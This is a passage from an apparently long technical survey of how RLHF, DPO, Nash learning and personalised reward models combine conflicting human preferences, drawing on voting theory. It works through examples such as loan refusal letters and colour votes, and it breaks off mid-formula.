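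Training amplifies even a narrow lead. At a steepness of 10, the best-fitting scores favour A by only 0.11. But with InstructGPT's drift penalty and a starting model that writes each letter half the time, the ideal model writes A 99.7% of the time, so four users in ten almost always get a letter they can't use.

### Ranking by Borda count

With more than two answers, a reward model has to reconcile many pairs at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how it does so when the data have "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are the instructions the annotator was following. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count:

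$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ chosen over } b)$$

n is the number of answers. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being chosen over another, with a comparison against itself counting as one half. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

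The reason is short. When the loss is at its lowest, raising or lowering any one score makes the fit worse. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for answer a gives

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b P(a \text{ chosen over } b)$$

so the scores must reproduce each answer's total wins, though not its result against any particular rival. The left side rises with a's score, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score.

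*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequence with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the favourite of a majority and beats each rival by three votes to two, which makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. But red wins 7 comparisons (2 against blue and 5 against green), blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the reward model puts red first. The best-fitting scores predict that red will beat blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of these people prefer red to blue.

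Borda counts can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the three who favour blue claimed to like red least, red's wins would fall from 7 to 4, and blue would come first with 6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when each person chooses without noise, an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's rankings. The count therefore reflects how many answers each person ranks below that answer, but not how much worse they are. In their example, most users of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant lose far more from its omission than the rest gain, yet the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit it.

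Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average utility if hidden differences add the same kind of independent random variation to every answer's utility. This could roughly hold when annotators misjudge answers at random. The loan letters don't meet the condition, because the variation is much larger for A than for B.

A Borda count also depends on which answers the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Shirali and colleagues, gives an example with two equally large groups. One group gives three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. It also has the highest Borda count when the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons. If that share rises to 4%, the first answer overtakes it, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data in the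 same proportions wouldn't correct this.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys, then simulated choices from those estimates. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The problem can therefore arise without contrived preferences, but these simulated results don't measure how often it affects actual reward models.

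### Measuring the loss

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose. It divides the best average utility any permitted model could achieve by the average utility of the model the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations, so a distortion of 1 would mean no loss. In the letters example at a steepness of 10, a method that always writes A has a ratio of 0.88/0.60, or about 1.47.

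They compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give answers scores. Nash learning looks for a model whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model. In the example of five people choosing a colour, that model always picks blue. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time. Without a drift limit, Nash learning is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

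The bounds are built around one quantity:

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

D(β) is the slope of the σ curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β, so it measures how much the curve bends over the range of possible preferences. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β), and Nash learning achieves this bound. Without a drift limit, RLHF's distortion is at most D(β) squared, and for large β it is at least about β, which is roughly twice Nash learning's distortion. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

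| Steepness (β) | Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider a steepness of 4.6 plausible, since it means a user picks the worst possible answer over the best one in 1% of comparisons. At that steepness, Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the achievable average utility.

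The populations behind these limits are extreme. At a steepness of 10, suppose 4.8% of users give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining users give that answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's faint one cancel, so every comparison splits evenly. The minority's favorite has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the others' 0.0095, but it can't be identified from even splits. If each user made several comparisons, a method that linked them might identify it, but RLHF and Nash learning still wouldn't.

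A drift limit makes RLHF's worst-case distortion much larger, and it can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers, and nearly all the comparisons involve one that the starting model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between the other two answers, and so scores those two in the wrong order. The drift limit then forces the trained model to choose between them. If the pairs are also selected so that certain answers tend to appear together, the distortion has no upper bound.

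These results are a good reason to be careful with comparisons of answers from a model other than the starting model. They are weaker evidence against drawing both answers from the starting model, because Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case. The results also assume unlimited data, the same steepness for everyone, utilities between 0 and 1, and a model that can give any probability to each answer to a prompt. Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF, but it doesn't always do better. With the loan letters at a steepness of 10 and no drift limit, both always write A.

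### Axioms from voting theory

Another way to judge a method is to list conditions that any fair way of combining preferences should meet, which voting theorists call axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examined two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model is able to express it, the reward model produces that ranking.

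They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting fails both conditions when the reward is linear, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features. The majority failure is expected after the colour example, but it is surprising that the method can overrule a preference that everyone shares.

Their proof begins with three answers that differ in two features, which can be called brevity and warmth. The first answer has brevity 2 and warmth 1, the second has 1 for both, and the third has 0 for both. All the annotators like warmth (weight 0.5), but 60% like brevity (weight 1) and 40% dislike it (weight −1). The first group therefore ranks the answers in the order given, and the second group ranks them in reverse. The best-fitting reward model gives brevity a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of exactly zero. It predicts the majority's choice for every pair of these answers without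 using warmth. If one answer is warmer than another by 1 and less brief by 0.1, every annotator prefers it, but the reward model ranks it lower.

Ge and colleagues add further answers so that the model contradicts a unanimous preference between answers the annotators have ranked. If each answer could have its own score, Bradley–Terry fitting would preserve unanimous preferences, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count. The failure arises because the answers share weights, as they must for a reward model to score text it hasn't seen. But large reward models aren't limited to known features, so the theorem doesn't establish how often they contradict unanimous preferences.

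Using only the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency, but any linear method that does this still violates Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule called leximax Copeland, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes while respecting every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that can handle incomplete rankings and majority cycles, and reports fewer violations of both axioms than Bradley–Terry fitting.

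Satisfying the majority axiom doesn't help the minority in the letters example. When people choose without noise, A is the Condorcet winner, so the axiom requires a reward model to rank A first even though B has the higher average utility. People can therefore criticize Borda count both for ignoring majorities and for ignoring strength of preference, and fixing one problem can make the other worse.

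### When each pair has one label

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many axioms. Their explanation is that developers usually have only one annotator judge each pair, so the recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beat. An answer that beat all its rivals has the most wins, so the reward model ranks it first. They proved that with one label per pair, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always finds a Condorcet winner if there is one.

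However, this is the Condorcet winner of the collected labels, which may not be the winner among the people. Suppose a developer asks a different randomly chosen person about each pair of colours in the earlier example. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and beats green with probability 0.6, so it wins both comparisons 36% of the time. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so it wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. Blue is therefore less likely to come first than red, even though a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. If one random person judged all three pairs, the reward model would reproduce that person's ranking, which puts blue first 60% of the time.

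A real reward model also gives similar answers similar scores, so even if each pair is labeled only once, the labels on thousands of similar pairs can act like many labels on one pair and bring back intermediate win rates. The theorem avoids this by giving every answer its own score. The theorem explains how RLHF can produce results consistent with its labels, but it's a weak explanation of why users like those results.

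Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour here "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money on annotators. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair take a majority vote before fitting. This finds a Condorcet winner of all the labels and, with complete rankings, also satisfies Pareto optimality. But the vote discards the margin of victory, along with any information that noise had provided about strength of preference.

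### Repairs that keep one model

A developer who wants to keep a single model could change what it aims for. For the letters example without noise or a drift penalty, the options lead to very different results:

| Aim | What the model writes | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score or Nash learning | Always A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Proportional shares | A 60% of the time | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
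| Max-min | A one time in six | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Highest average utility | Always B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim to represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. They object that when support for an answer moves from just under half to just over, RLHF or Nash learning can switch from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Their method uses the comparisons to estimate what share of people could have each answer as their favourite, then gives each answer a probability that reflects its share. It doesn't need to know who made which choice. Since different populations can produce the same comparisons, the shares are only partly known, and the method guarantees only a minimum degree of proportionality. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. But proportionality depends only on first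 choices, so the model keeps writing A for people who can't use it, although B would suit everyone fairly well.

A max-min objective selects the model whose worst-served group fares best. Group size doesn't affect this choice, so the result in the table would be the same if the minority were 1% of users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists max-min training and Nash learning among the methods that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, though it describes some of the links to voting theory as preprint-level work. Kim and colleagues point out that such methods generally assume the developer knows each annotator's group, which is often unknown.

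Shirali and colleagues raise the deeper problem that max-min depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero, which comparisons don't determine. Subtracting 1 from both of the majority's utilities, making them 0 and −0.2, changes no choices, but it makes the majority the worse-off group whenever the model writes B, so max-min switches to always writing A. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities (plus a constant) gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such shifts. They recommend the plain average but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

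The argument is convincing when comparisons are the only evidence. A developer who also knew what each person finds unacceptable could set the zeros there, and max-min would then make sense. Distortion has a similar weakness because it is a ratio of utilities, which also changes when the zeros move.

One of Shirali and colleagues' own examples shows why someone might still want max-min. Of three equal groups, the first gives a long summary a utility of 4 and a short one 0, the second does the reverse, and the third gives both 0. All three give a medium summary 1. Borda count narrowly favours the medium summary. Shirali and colleagues criticise this result as promoting mediocrity, because the long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages only 1. But max-min would also choose the medium summary, because it is the only one that leaves no group with zero.

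Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more cautious use of a single model. Their reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer, and training can then aim for a high score near the bottom of the spread instead of a high average. In their test, a standard reward model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Using the lowest hundredth of the predicted spread cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The approach suits cases where a strong objection should count heavily. It can't help with the letters if all it has is a 60–40 vote, because the vote doesn't show which letter's utility varies more.

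### Learning the average from user types

A developer aiming for the highest average utility needs more than anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues call a group of people with the same utilities a user type. They study how much the developer needs to know about these types to train a single model directly on comparisons, as DPO does.

The smallest useful addition is to link two choices made by the same person. DPO in effect assumes that a population chooses as its average member would. With the letters at a steepness of 1, the average difference between A and B is −0.28, which predicts a 43.0% share for A. The true share is 43.7%, because people vary around the average and the σ curve bends. Linked choices let a developer estimate how much they vary, and the corrected prediction is

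$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

where Δ̄ is the average difference in utility multiplied by steepness, V is the variance of that difference between people, and σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. This gives 43.6%. In a small simulation with three user types, the correction moved DPO's output towards the model with the highest average reward.

The correction is an approximation that works best when choices are noisy. At a steepness of 10, A's true share is 53%, but the uncorrected prediction is 6% and the corrected one is 88%. Linked choices are easy to collect, but they don't guarantee the right answer when people have firm preferences.

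With much more information, a guarantee is possible. Suppose one person of every type judges each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. If Δ_u is the difference between A and B for type u, again multiplied by steepness, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(\text{all choose A} \mid \text{all agree}) = \frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)+\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

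Multiplying the odds of each choice adds up the utility differences, so unanimous choices give the total difference, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. In the letters example, if three of five equally common types have the majority's utilities and two have the minority's, unanimous groups pick B four times as often as A at a steepness of 1. At a steepness of 10, they almost always pick B, although A wins most of the individual choices.

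The developer has to discard most of the pairs, because the five people agree on only about 6% of showings at a steepness of 1, and on about one in 590 at a steepness of 10. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for a broad class of DPO-like losses, those that take account of a prompt and its answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give the answers. With more than three types, any such loss that is certain to find the best model, given enough data, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer using one must therefore choose between consistency, which means finding the best model given enough data, and sample efficiency, which means making use of all the data.

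One experiment shows the benefit of consistency but understates its cost. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with the choices of three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO on anonymous labels ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, and the consistent loss raised this to 71.7%. For reward models, the figure rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But to build the unanimous dataset, they sampled the three types' choices on each pair repeatedly until all three agreed. Real annotators would have to be paid for every failed attempt, and those with firm, opposed preferences might never agree.

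Shirali and colleagues suggest avoiding the dilemma by giving up direct training. A developer can fit a separate reward model to each type, average their scores, relabel the comparisons using the averages, and train one model on the new labels with DPO. This uses every comparison, including those on which people disagree, and leads to the right average if the separate reward models are accurate. But the developer has to train and store a reward model for every type, and needs enough comparisons from each to learn what its members want.

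## Learning a separate reward function for each person

Fitting one reward model to each type of user extends naturally to treating each person as a separate type. A personal reward model takes the person as an extra input and scores an answer as r(x, y | u), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and u is the person being served. The loss is the same as for a shared reward model, except that both scores are computed for the person who made the choice. The blunt refusal letter can then score higher for one user and the warm letter for another, without one user's preference overriding the other's. The training set needs only one more field, a code that links choices made by the same person.

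Learning a separate reward function for each person is hard because each person makes few choices. InstructGPT's reward model learned from roughly 330,000 pairs, while participants in PRISM had only 5.7 conversations each on average, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *One Adapts to Any* that a separate model for each person overfits their few choices, while a single model for everyone can't capture how people differ. Personal reward models therefore learn most of their parameters from everybody's choices and only a small part from each person's own.

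### Two choices that fit two different people

Suppose a user's score for a letter is a weighted sum of two features, directness and warmth. In the first of her two choices, she picked a letter that was more direct by 1 than the one she rejected and equally warm, so the feature difference (chosen minus rejected) was (1, 0). In the second, she picked a letter that was less direct by 1 but warmer by 2, a difference of (−1, 2).

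Weights of (1, 0.8) fit both choices, because they give the chosen letters leads of 1 and 0.6. Weights of (1, 2) also fit, with leads of 1 and 3. Now a new pair comes up, in which one letter is less direct by 1 and warmer by 1, a difference of (−1, 1). The first set of weights gives the warmer letter a lead of −0.2 and the second gives it a lead of 1:

| Weights on directness and warmth | Probability of her first choice | Probability of her second choice | Probability of picking the warmer letter in the new pair |
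|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 73% | 65% | 45% |
| (1, 2) | 73% | 95% | 73% |

Her choices suggest only that she likes directness and gives warmth more than half as much weight as directness. Her choice on the new pair depends on whether she gives warmth more weight than directness, which neither earlier choice tested.

The second set of weights gives her choices a higher probability, but this isn't good evidence that those weights are the right ones. Multiplying the first set by ten, to (10, 8), raises the probability of both choices above 99% and still favours the more direct letter in the new pair. With so few choices, a better fit may only reflect a higher choice steepness.

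She could settle the matter by comparing the new pair herself, but she won't answer thousands of such questions. The alternative is to learn from other people which features matter and which combinations of weights are common. Several designs do this:

| Design | What everyone shares | What stays personal |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward functions | A few reward functions | One weight for each function |
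| Meta-learned starting point | The reward functions and the starting weights | The weights after a few training steps |
| Ideal point | A map of answers and a few prototype points | A position among the prototypes |
| Latent vector | An encoder and a reward model | A short list of numbers computed from past choices |
| Past choices in the prompt | The whole network | The text of the past choices |

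### Shared reward functions with personal weights

*LoRe* (2025) and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, build each person's reward from the same K reward functions:

$$r(x,y\mid u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Training fits the functions φ to everyone's choices and each person's weights w to that person's own choices. The functions may not correspond to qualities as clear as directness or warmth, because training keeps whatever helps predict choices.

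Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe) treats each person's score for an answer as a weighted sum of a few shared functions. A table of 1,000 people's scores for 10,000 answers has ten million entries. If five functions are enough to reproduce it, the table reduces to five weights per person and five values per answer, or 55,000 numbers. Adding a person requires only five more weights, because the functions stay fixed.

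Building each person's reward function from a shared set of functions limits which people the model can represent. In the version that Lee, Kweon and colleagues describe, the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The model therefore can't represent someone who dislikes warmth unless one of the functions happens to reward coldness. Allowing negative weights would solve that problem, but the model still couldn't represent someone who cares about a quality that none of the functions measures.

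Cai and colleagues keep the weighted sum and also learn starting weights for new users. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), divides each training user's choices into two sets. An inner loop begins with the shared starting weights and adjusts them for a few steps on the first set. An outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the second set, then changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the same few steps would have worked better.

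The two choices about letters show how much the starting point can matter. Suppose training takes a single step of size 0.5. Each choice then moves the weights by 0.5 times its feature difference times the model's probability for the opposite choice. Starting from (0, 0), the step leads to (0, 0.5), which gives the user a 62% chance of picking the warmer letter in the new pair. If training on earlier users had set the starting weights to (2, 1), a step on the same two choices would lead to about (1.81, 1.50) and a 42% chance. The prediction about this user therefore depends on the earlier users, which helps if she resembles them.

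To protect unusual users, MRM gives more weight in the outer loop to people whose choices the adapted model predicts badly. This makes sense if those people have rare but stable preferences. But someone who chooses erratically also has a high loss, and extra weight on that person teaches the model nothing useful. A developer would need repeated choices from the same person to tell rare preferences from erratic ones.

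Lee, Kweon and colleagues instead try to measure how uncertain the model's estimate of each person's preferences is. An encoder turns each past choice into an estimate of the person's position in a space of preferences, with a variance for its uncertainty. The method averages these estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance, and uses the result to calculate the person's weights on the shared reward functions. For example, an estimate of 1 with variance 1 and an estimate of 3 with variance 0.25 combine to 2.6, with variance 0.2.

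The combined variance is always smaller than the variance of any single estimate. Two choices that point in opposite directions therefore reduce the model's uncertainty about the person, although they should increase it. The encoder can't compensate by giving conflicting choices a high variance, because it processes each choice separately.

### Ideal points and latent vectors

A positive weight on warmth implies that a warmer letter is always better, other things being equal. Many people want some warmth but not a gushing letter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, allow for this with an ideal point, an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. Each person has a preferred position on a map of possible answers, and an answer scores higher the closer it is to that position:

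$$r(x,y\mid u) = -\lVert f(x,y)-f(a_u)\rVert^2,\qquad a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k$$

Here f is the shared map, a_u is the person's ideal point and the p_k are K shared prototype points. The personal weights are non-negative and sum to one, so each ideal point lies between the prototypes. If warmth were the only dimension, someone with an ideal point of 2 would prefer a letter at 2.5 to one at 1, and either to one at 5. A second version of PAL makes the ideal point depend on the prompt, so a person can want warmth in a letter to a friend and none in an answer about tax.

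Chen and colleagues tested PAL on comparisons of summaries with simulated users. A majority group always preferred the longer summary, and a minority always preferred the shorter one. For users in the training data, PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of choices, about the same as the 91.0% of an earlier personalised form of DPO. For new users who had supplied ten choices each, PAL predicted 91.6% and the earlier method 55.3%. PAL had two prototypes for two kinds of user, so the ten choices only had to show whether a new user preferred long or short summaries.

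In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) represent each person by a latent vector, a short list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A shared encoder reads some of the person's choices and outputs a probability distribution q over possible vectors z. A shared reward model then scores answers given z. Training maximises

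$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}},z)-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}},z)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \text{past choices})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part rewards vectors that help predict the person's choices. The KL penalty pulls q towards a common distribution p, so the encoder should narrow the range of vectors only when the choices provide enough evidence. The method is called variational preference learning (VPL).

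Keeping a distribution also lets the developer choose useful questions. If the plausible vectors for our user include one that acts like weights of (1, 0.8) and another like (1, 2), the pair with difference (−1, 1) is useful because the two vectors predict opposite choices. Poddar and colleagues needed significantly fewer choices per person in their simulated tasks when they selected questions this way.

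Comparisons don't determine the scale of a person's utilities, so the reward model may spread one user's scores between −10 and 10 and another's between −1 and 1. If a single language model trains on both, the first user's rewards can dominate. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw scores with bounded values based on how often an answer would win comparisons. This makes training steadier, but it can't recover how much each person cares.

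VPL can also fail in a way that is easy to miss. Lee, Kweon and colleagues cite evidence that with few choices per person, the encoder can collapse and output nearly the same distribution for everybody. The KL penalty is then close to zero, and the personal reward model has become a shared one.

### Past choices in the prompt

In the simplest design, the developer puts a person's past comparisons into the prompt, marks which answers the person chose, and has the network score a new answer. The network has no parameters specific to that person. Training on comparisons from many people should teach it to infer a person's preferences from the examples, an ability called in-context learning.

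Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified network of this kind can keep making errors about a new person even with unlimited past choices from that person. The single-layer network averages the feature differences between the person's chosen and rejected answers, then uses the same fixed linear map for everyone to turn this average into predictions.

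Averages of choices don't grow in proportion to the weights behind them. Suppose a user has weights of 4 on directness and 1 on warmth, and each past pair differed by 1 in just one of the two features. She picked the more direct letter 98% of the time and the warmer one 73% of the time. Subtracting the share of opposite choices leaves net preferences of 0.96 and 0.46, so her preference for directness looks about twice as strong as her preference for warmth, although it is four times as strong. If the fixed map treats the two features alike, it gets some pairs wrong. For example, suppose one letter is 1 lower in directness and 3 higher in warmth than another. Her true weights give the warmer letter a relative score of −4 + 3 = −1, which favors the more direct letter, but the network's estimate is proportional to −0.96 + 3 × 0.46 = 0.42, which favors the warmer one.

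Sun and colleagues conclude that in-context adaptation from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures". Their proof doesn't support a claim that broad. The average in the example determines the weights, since a nonlinear function can turn 0.96 and 0.46 back into 4 and 1. A single linear map can't do this for everyone, but a larger network might. Chidambaram and colleagues' result that many varied comparisons can identify one person's weights also suggests that the claim is too broad.

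Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and a stronger preference gets there sooner. If z is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and t is the response time in suitable units, then

$$\text{difference in utility} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } z}{\text{average of } t}$$

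For the user above, a difference of 4 gives an average z of 0.96 and an average t of 0.12, while a difference of 1 gives an average z of 0.46 and an average t of 0.23. From these averages, the formula returns the original differences of 4 and 1, so the linear map now works.

In synthetic tests on kinds of people absent from the training data, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. Accuracy on familiar kinds of people fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. The method needs averages, which Sun and colleagues obtain by pooling several annotators who share the same preferences. In data on 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, they also grouped a few participants and treated them as one new type. To get averages for one person, that person would have to answer the same question repeatedly. Response times for chatbot answers would be harder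 to interpret, because a long answer takes longer to read however strongly the reader feels about it.

### Learning the shared features from different people

Personal weights are useful only if the shared features are right. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) examines when a developer can learn both the weights and the features from a group's choices. Kang assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of the shared features and that a fixed set of users keeps returning. In each round, a user picks from a set of answers, and the learner refits the features and everyone's weights. The learner's regret for that round is the reward the user would lose by getting the answer with the highest fitted score instead of their true favourite. Kang counts learning as efficient if total regret stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds there are.

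According to Kang, this requires user diversity. The users' weights must cover every direction in which an error in the shared features could change somebody's best answer. A simple sufficient condition uses the matrix

$$G=\text{average over users of } w_u w_u^{\top}$$

and requires it to have full rank, so that no error in the features is invisible to all users. If every user gives directness and warmth equal weight, G fails the test. Their choices reveal only the sum of the two features, and a model that mistakes some directness for warmth predicts those choices equally well. Two users with weights (1, 0.8) and (1, 2) pass, because their matrix has a determinant of 0.36 and so has full rank.

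Kang proves that total regret stays bounded if the diversity condition holds. If the condition fails, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learner in a broad class. When a developer learns from previously collected comparisons of the starting model's answers, the number of comparisons needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable average regret, so each halving of ε requires the same number of extra comparisons.

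The results depend on several assumptions:

- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two answers, and some model in the learner's class describes everybody's rewards exactly.
- The learner always finds the best-fitting model in that class, which must also satisfy technical conditions on continuity and boundedness.
- For practically every user and prompt, the best answer leads all others by at least some fixed margin.

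The last two assumptions seem to make the diversity condition redundant. If a model has nearly the right personal weights and its errors in the shared features barely affect any user's scores, it must score every answer nearly correctly for every user. Since the best answer leads by a fixed margin, these small errors can't displace it, so regret is zero and the slow case never arises. Kang's theorem for comparisons collected in advance also uses only the background assumptions, although the abstract links that result to diversity.

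Diversity matters more clearly for new users, whom the theory doesn't cover. Suppose a developer learns the features from people who all weigh directness and warmth equally, so their choices depend only on the sum of the two. A new user who likes directness and dislikes warmth chooses based on the difference, and the earlier choices revealed nothing about it.

Kang supplements the proofs with simulations. One has ten users, ten features and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user. In the quickest of three runs, the last mistake came in round 102,781, after each user had made about 10,000 choices. The results are consistent with the prediction of bounded regret, but all the simulated populations were diverse, so they don't test whether learning would be slower in a uniform population.

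### Building simulated users

Most tests of personal reward models use simulated users, because researchers can create as many as they like and know exactly what each one prefers. Two sets of simulated users are common.

Poddar and colleagues introduced UF-P, which is built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on several qualities. Each simulated user always picks the answer with the higher rating on one particular quality. UF-P-2 has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty. UF-P-4 adds one for following instructions and one for truthfulness.

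Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted many users with less obvious tastes. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight strong language models answer each one, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten:

$$r(x,y\mid u)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

For example, one of the reward models might score letter A higher by 2, and another might score letter B higher by 1. If only these two models matter to a user, then a user with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 prefers A by 0.5, and one with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers B by 0.4. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one. A single setting controls whether most users follow one reward model closely or blend many of them.

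The resulting users disagree with each other much more than personas do. When Zollo and colleagues asked a reward model to score answers on behalf of 500 described people, one answer won a majority for nearly 90% of prompts. Among 1,000 users built from weights, this happened for only about half of prompts. Among these users, at least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite for roughly 60% of prompts, compared with about 30% for the personas. Zollo and colleagues don't claim their users depict human behaviour faithfully. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures whose tasks were artificial but still helped researchers develop better methods.

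### Reversing a person's past choices

In September 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues used these simulated users in *Using Context Is Not Enough* to test whether a network that has a person's past choices in its prompt uses the information about which answer the person chose. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, to score answers with four of a user's past comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in some of those comparisons and left the rest of the text unchanged.

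Swapping a label in a user's history doesn't always change which option the user should choose on a new pair, so the researchers checked each swap against the rules that define the simulated users. They kept a swap only if at least one user fitted the altered history and every user who fitted it would make the opposite choice on the new pair. They also counted only pairs that the network had originally predicted correctly. A network that used the histories correctly would have reversed all of these predictions, but on average the networks reversed only 14.05% of them.

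The networks did make some use of the examples. On UF-P-2, adding past choices to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, and Llama's from 50% to nearly 100%. But on new prompts, Qwen was right only 53% of the time and Llama 52%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. The gap between training and test accuracy fits this explanation, since a network can memorise which histories go with which answers without learning what the labels mean.

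Telling the network to attend to the labels didn't reliably help. When an instruction explained the labels, Qwen's flip rate (the share of predictions it reversed) rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4.

These models are tiny by current standards and were trained on narrow data. He and colleagues found that larger AI judges gained a little from seeing the right annotator's choices instead of somebody else's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training a small network on past choices can fail in this way, but it doesn't establish that large models fail too.

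### Writing choices into the network

Wang and colleagues propose writing each past choice into the network's parameters instead of its prompt. Their method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), gives each user a personal copy of a few weight matrices, called fast weights. For past comparison i, the update is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^{+})^{\top} - \eta\, v\,(k_i^{-})^{\top}$$

W is the matrix, and η is a step size, set to 0.5. The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. The vector v comes from the last layer of the reward model and points roughly in the direction that raises the score. When the network later processes a new answer with representation k, one past comparison adds

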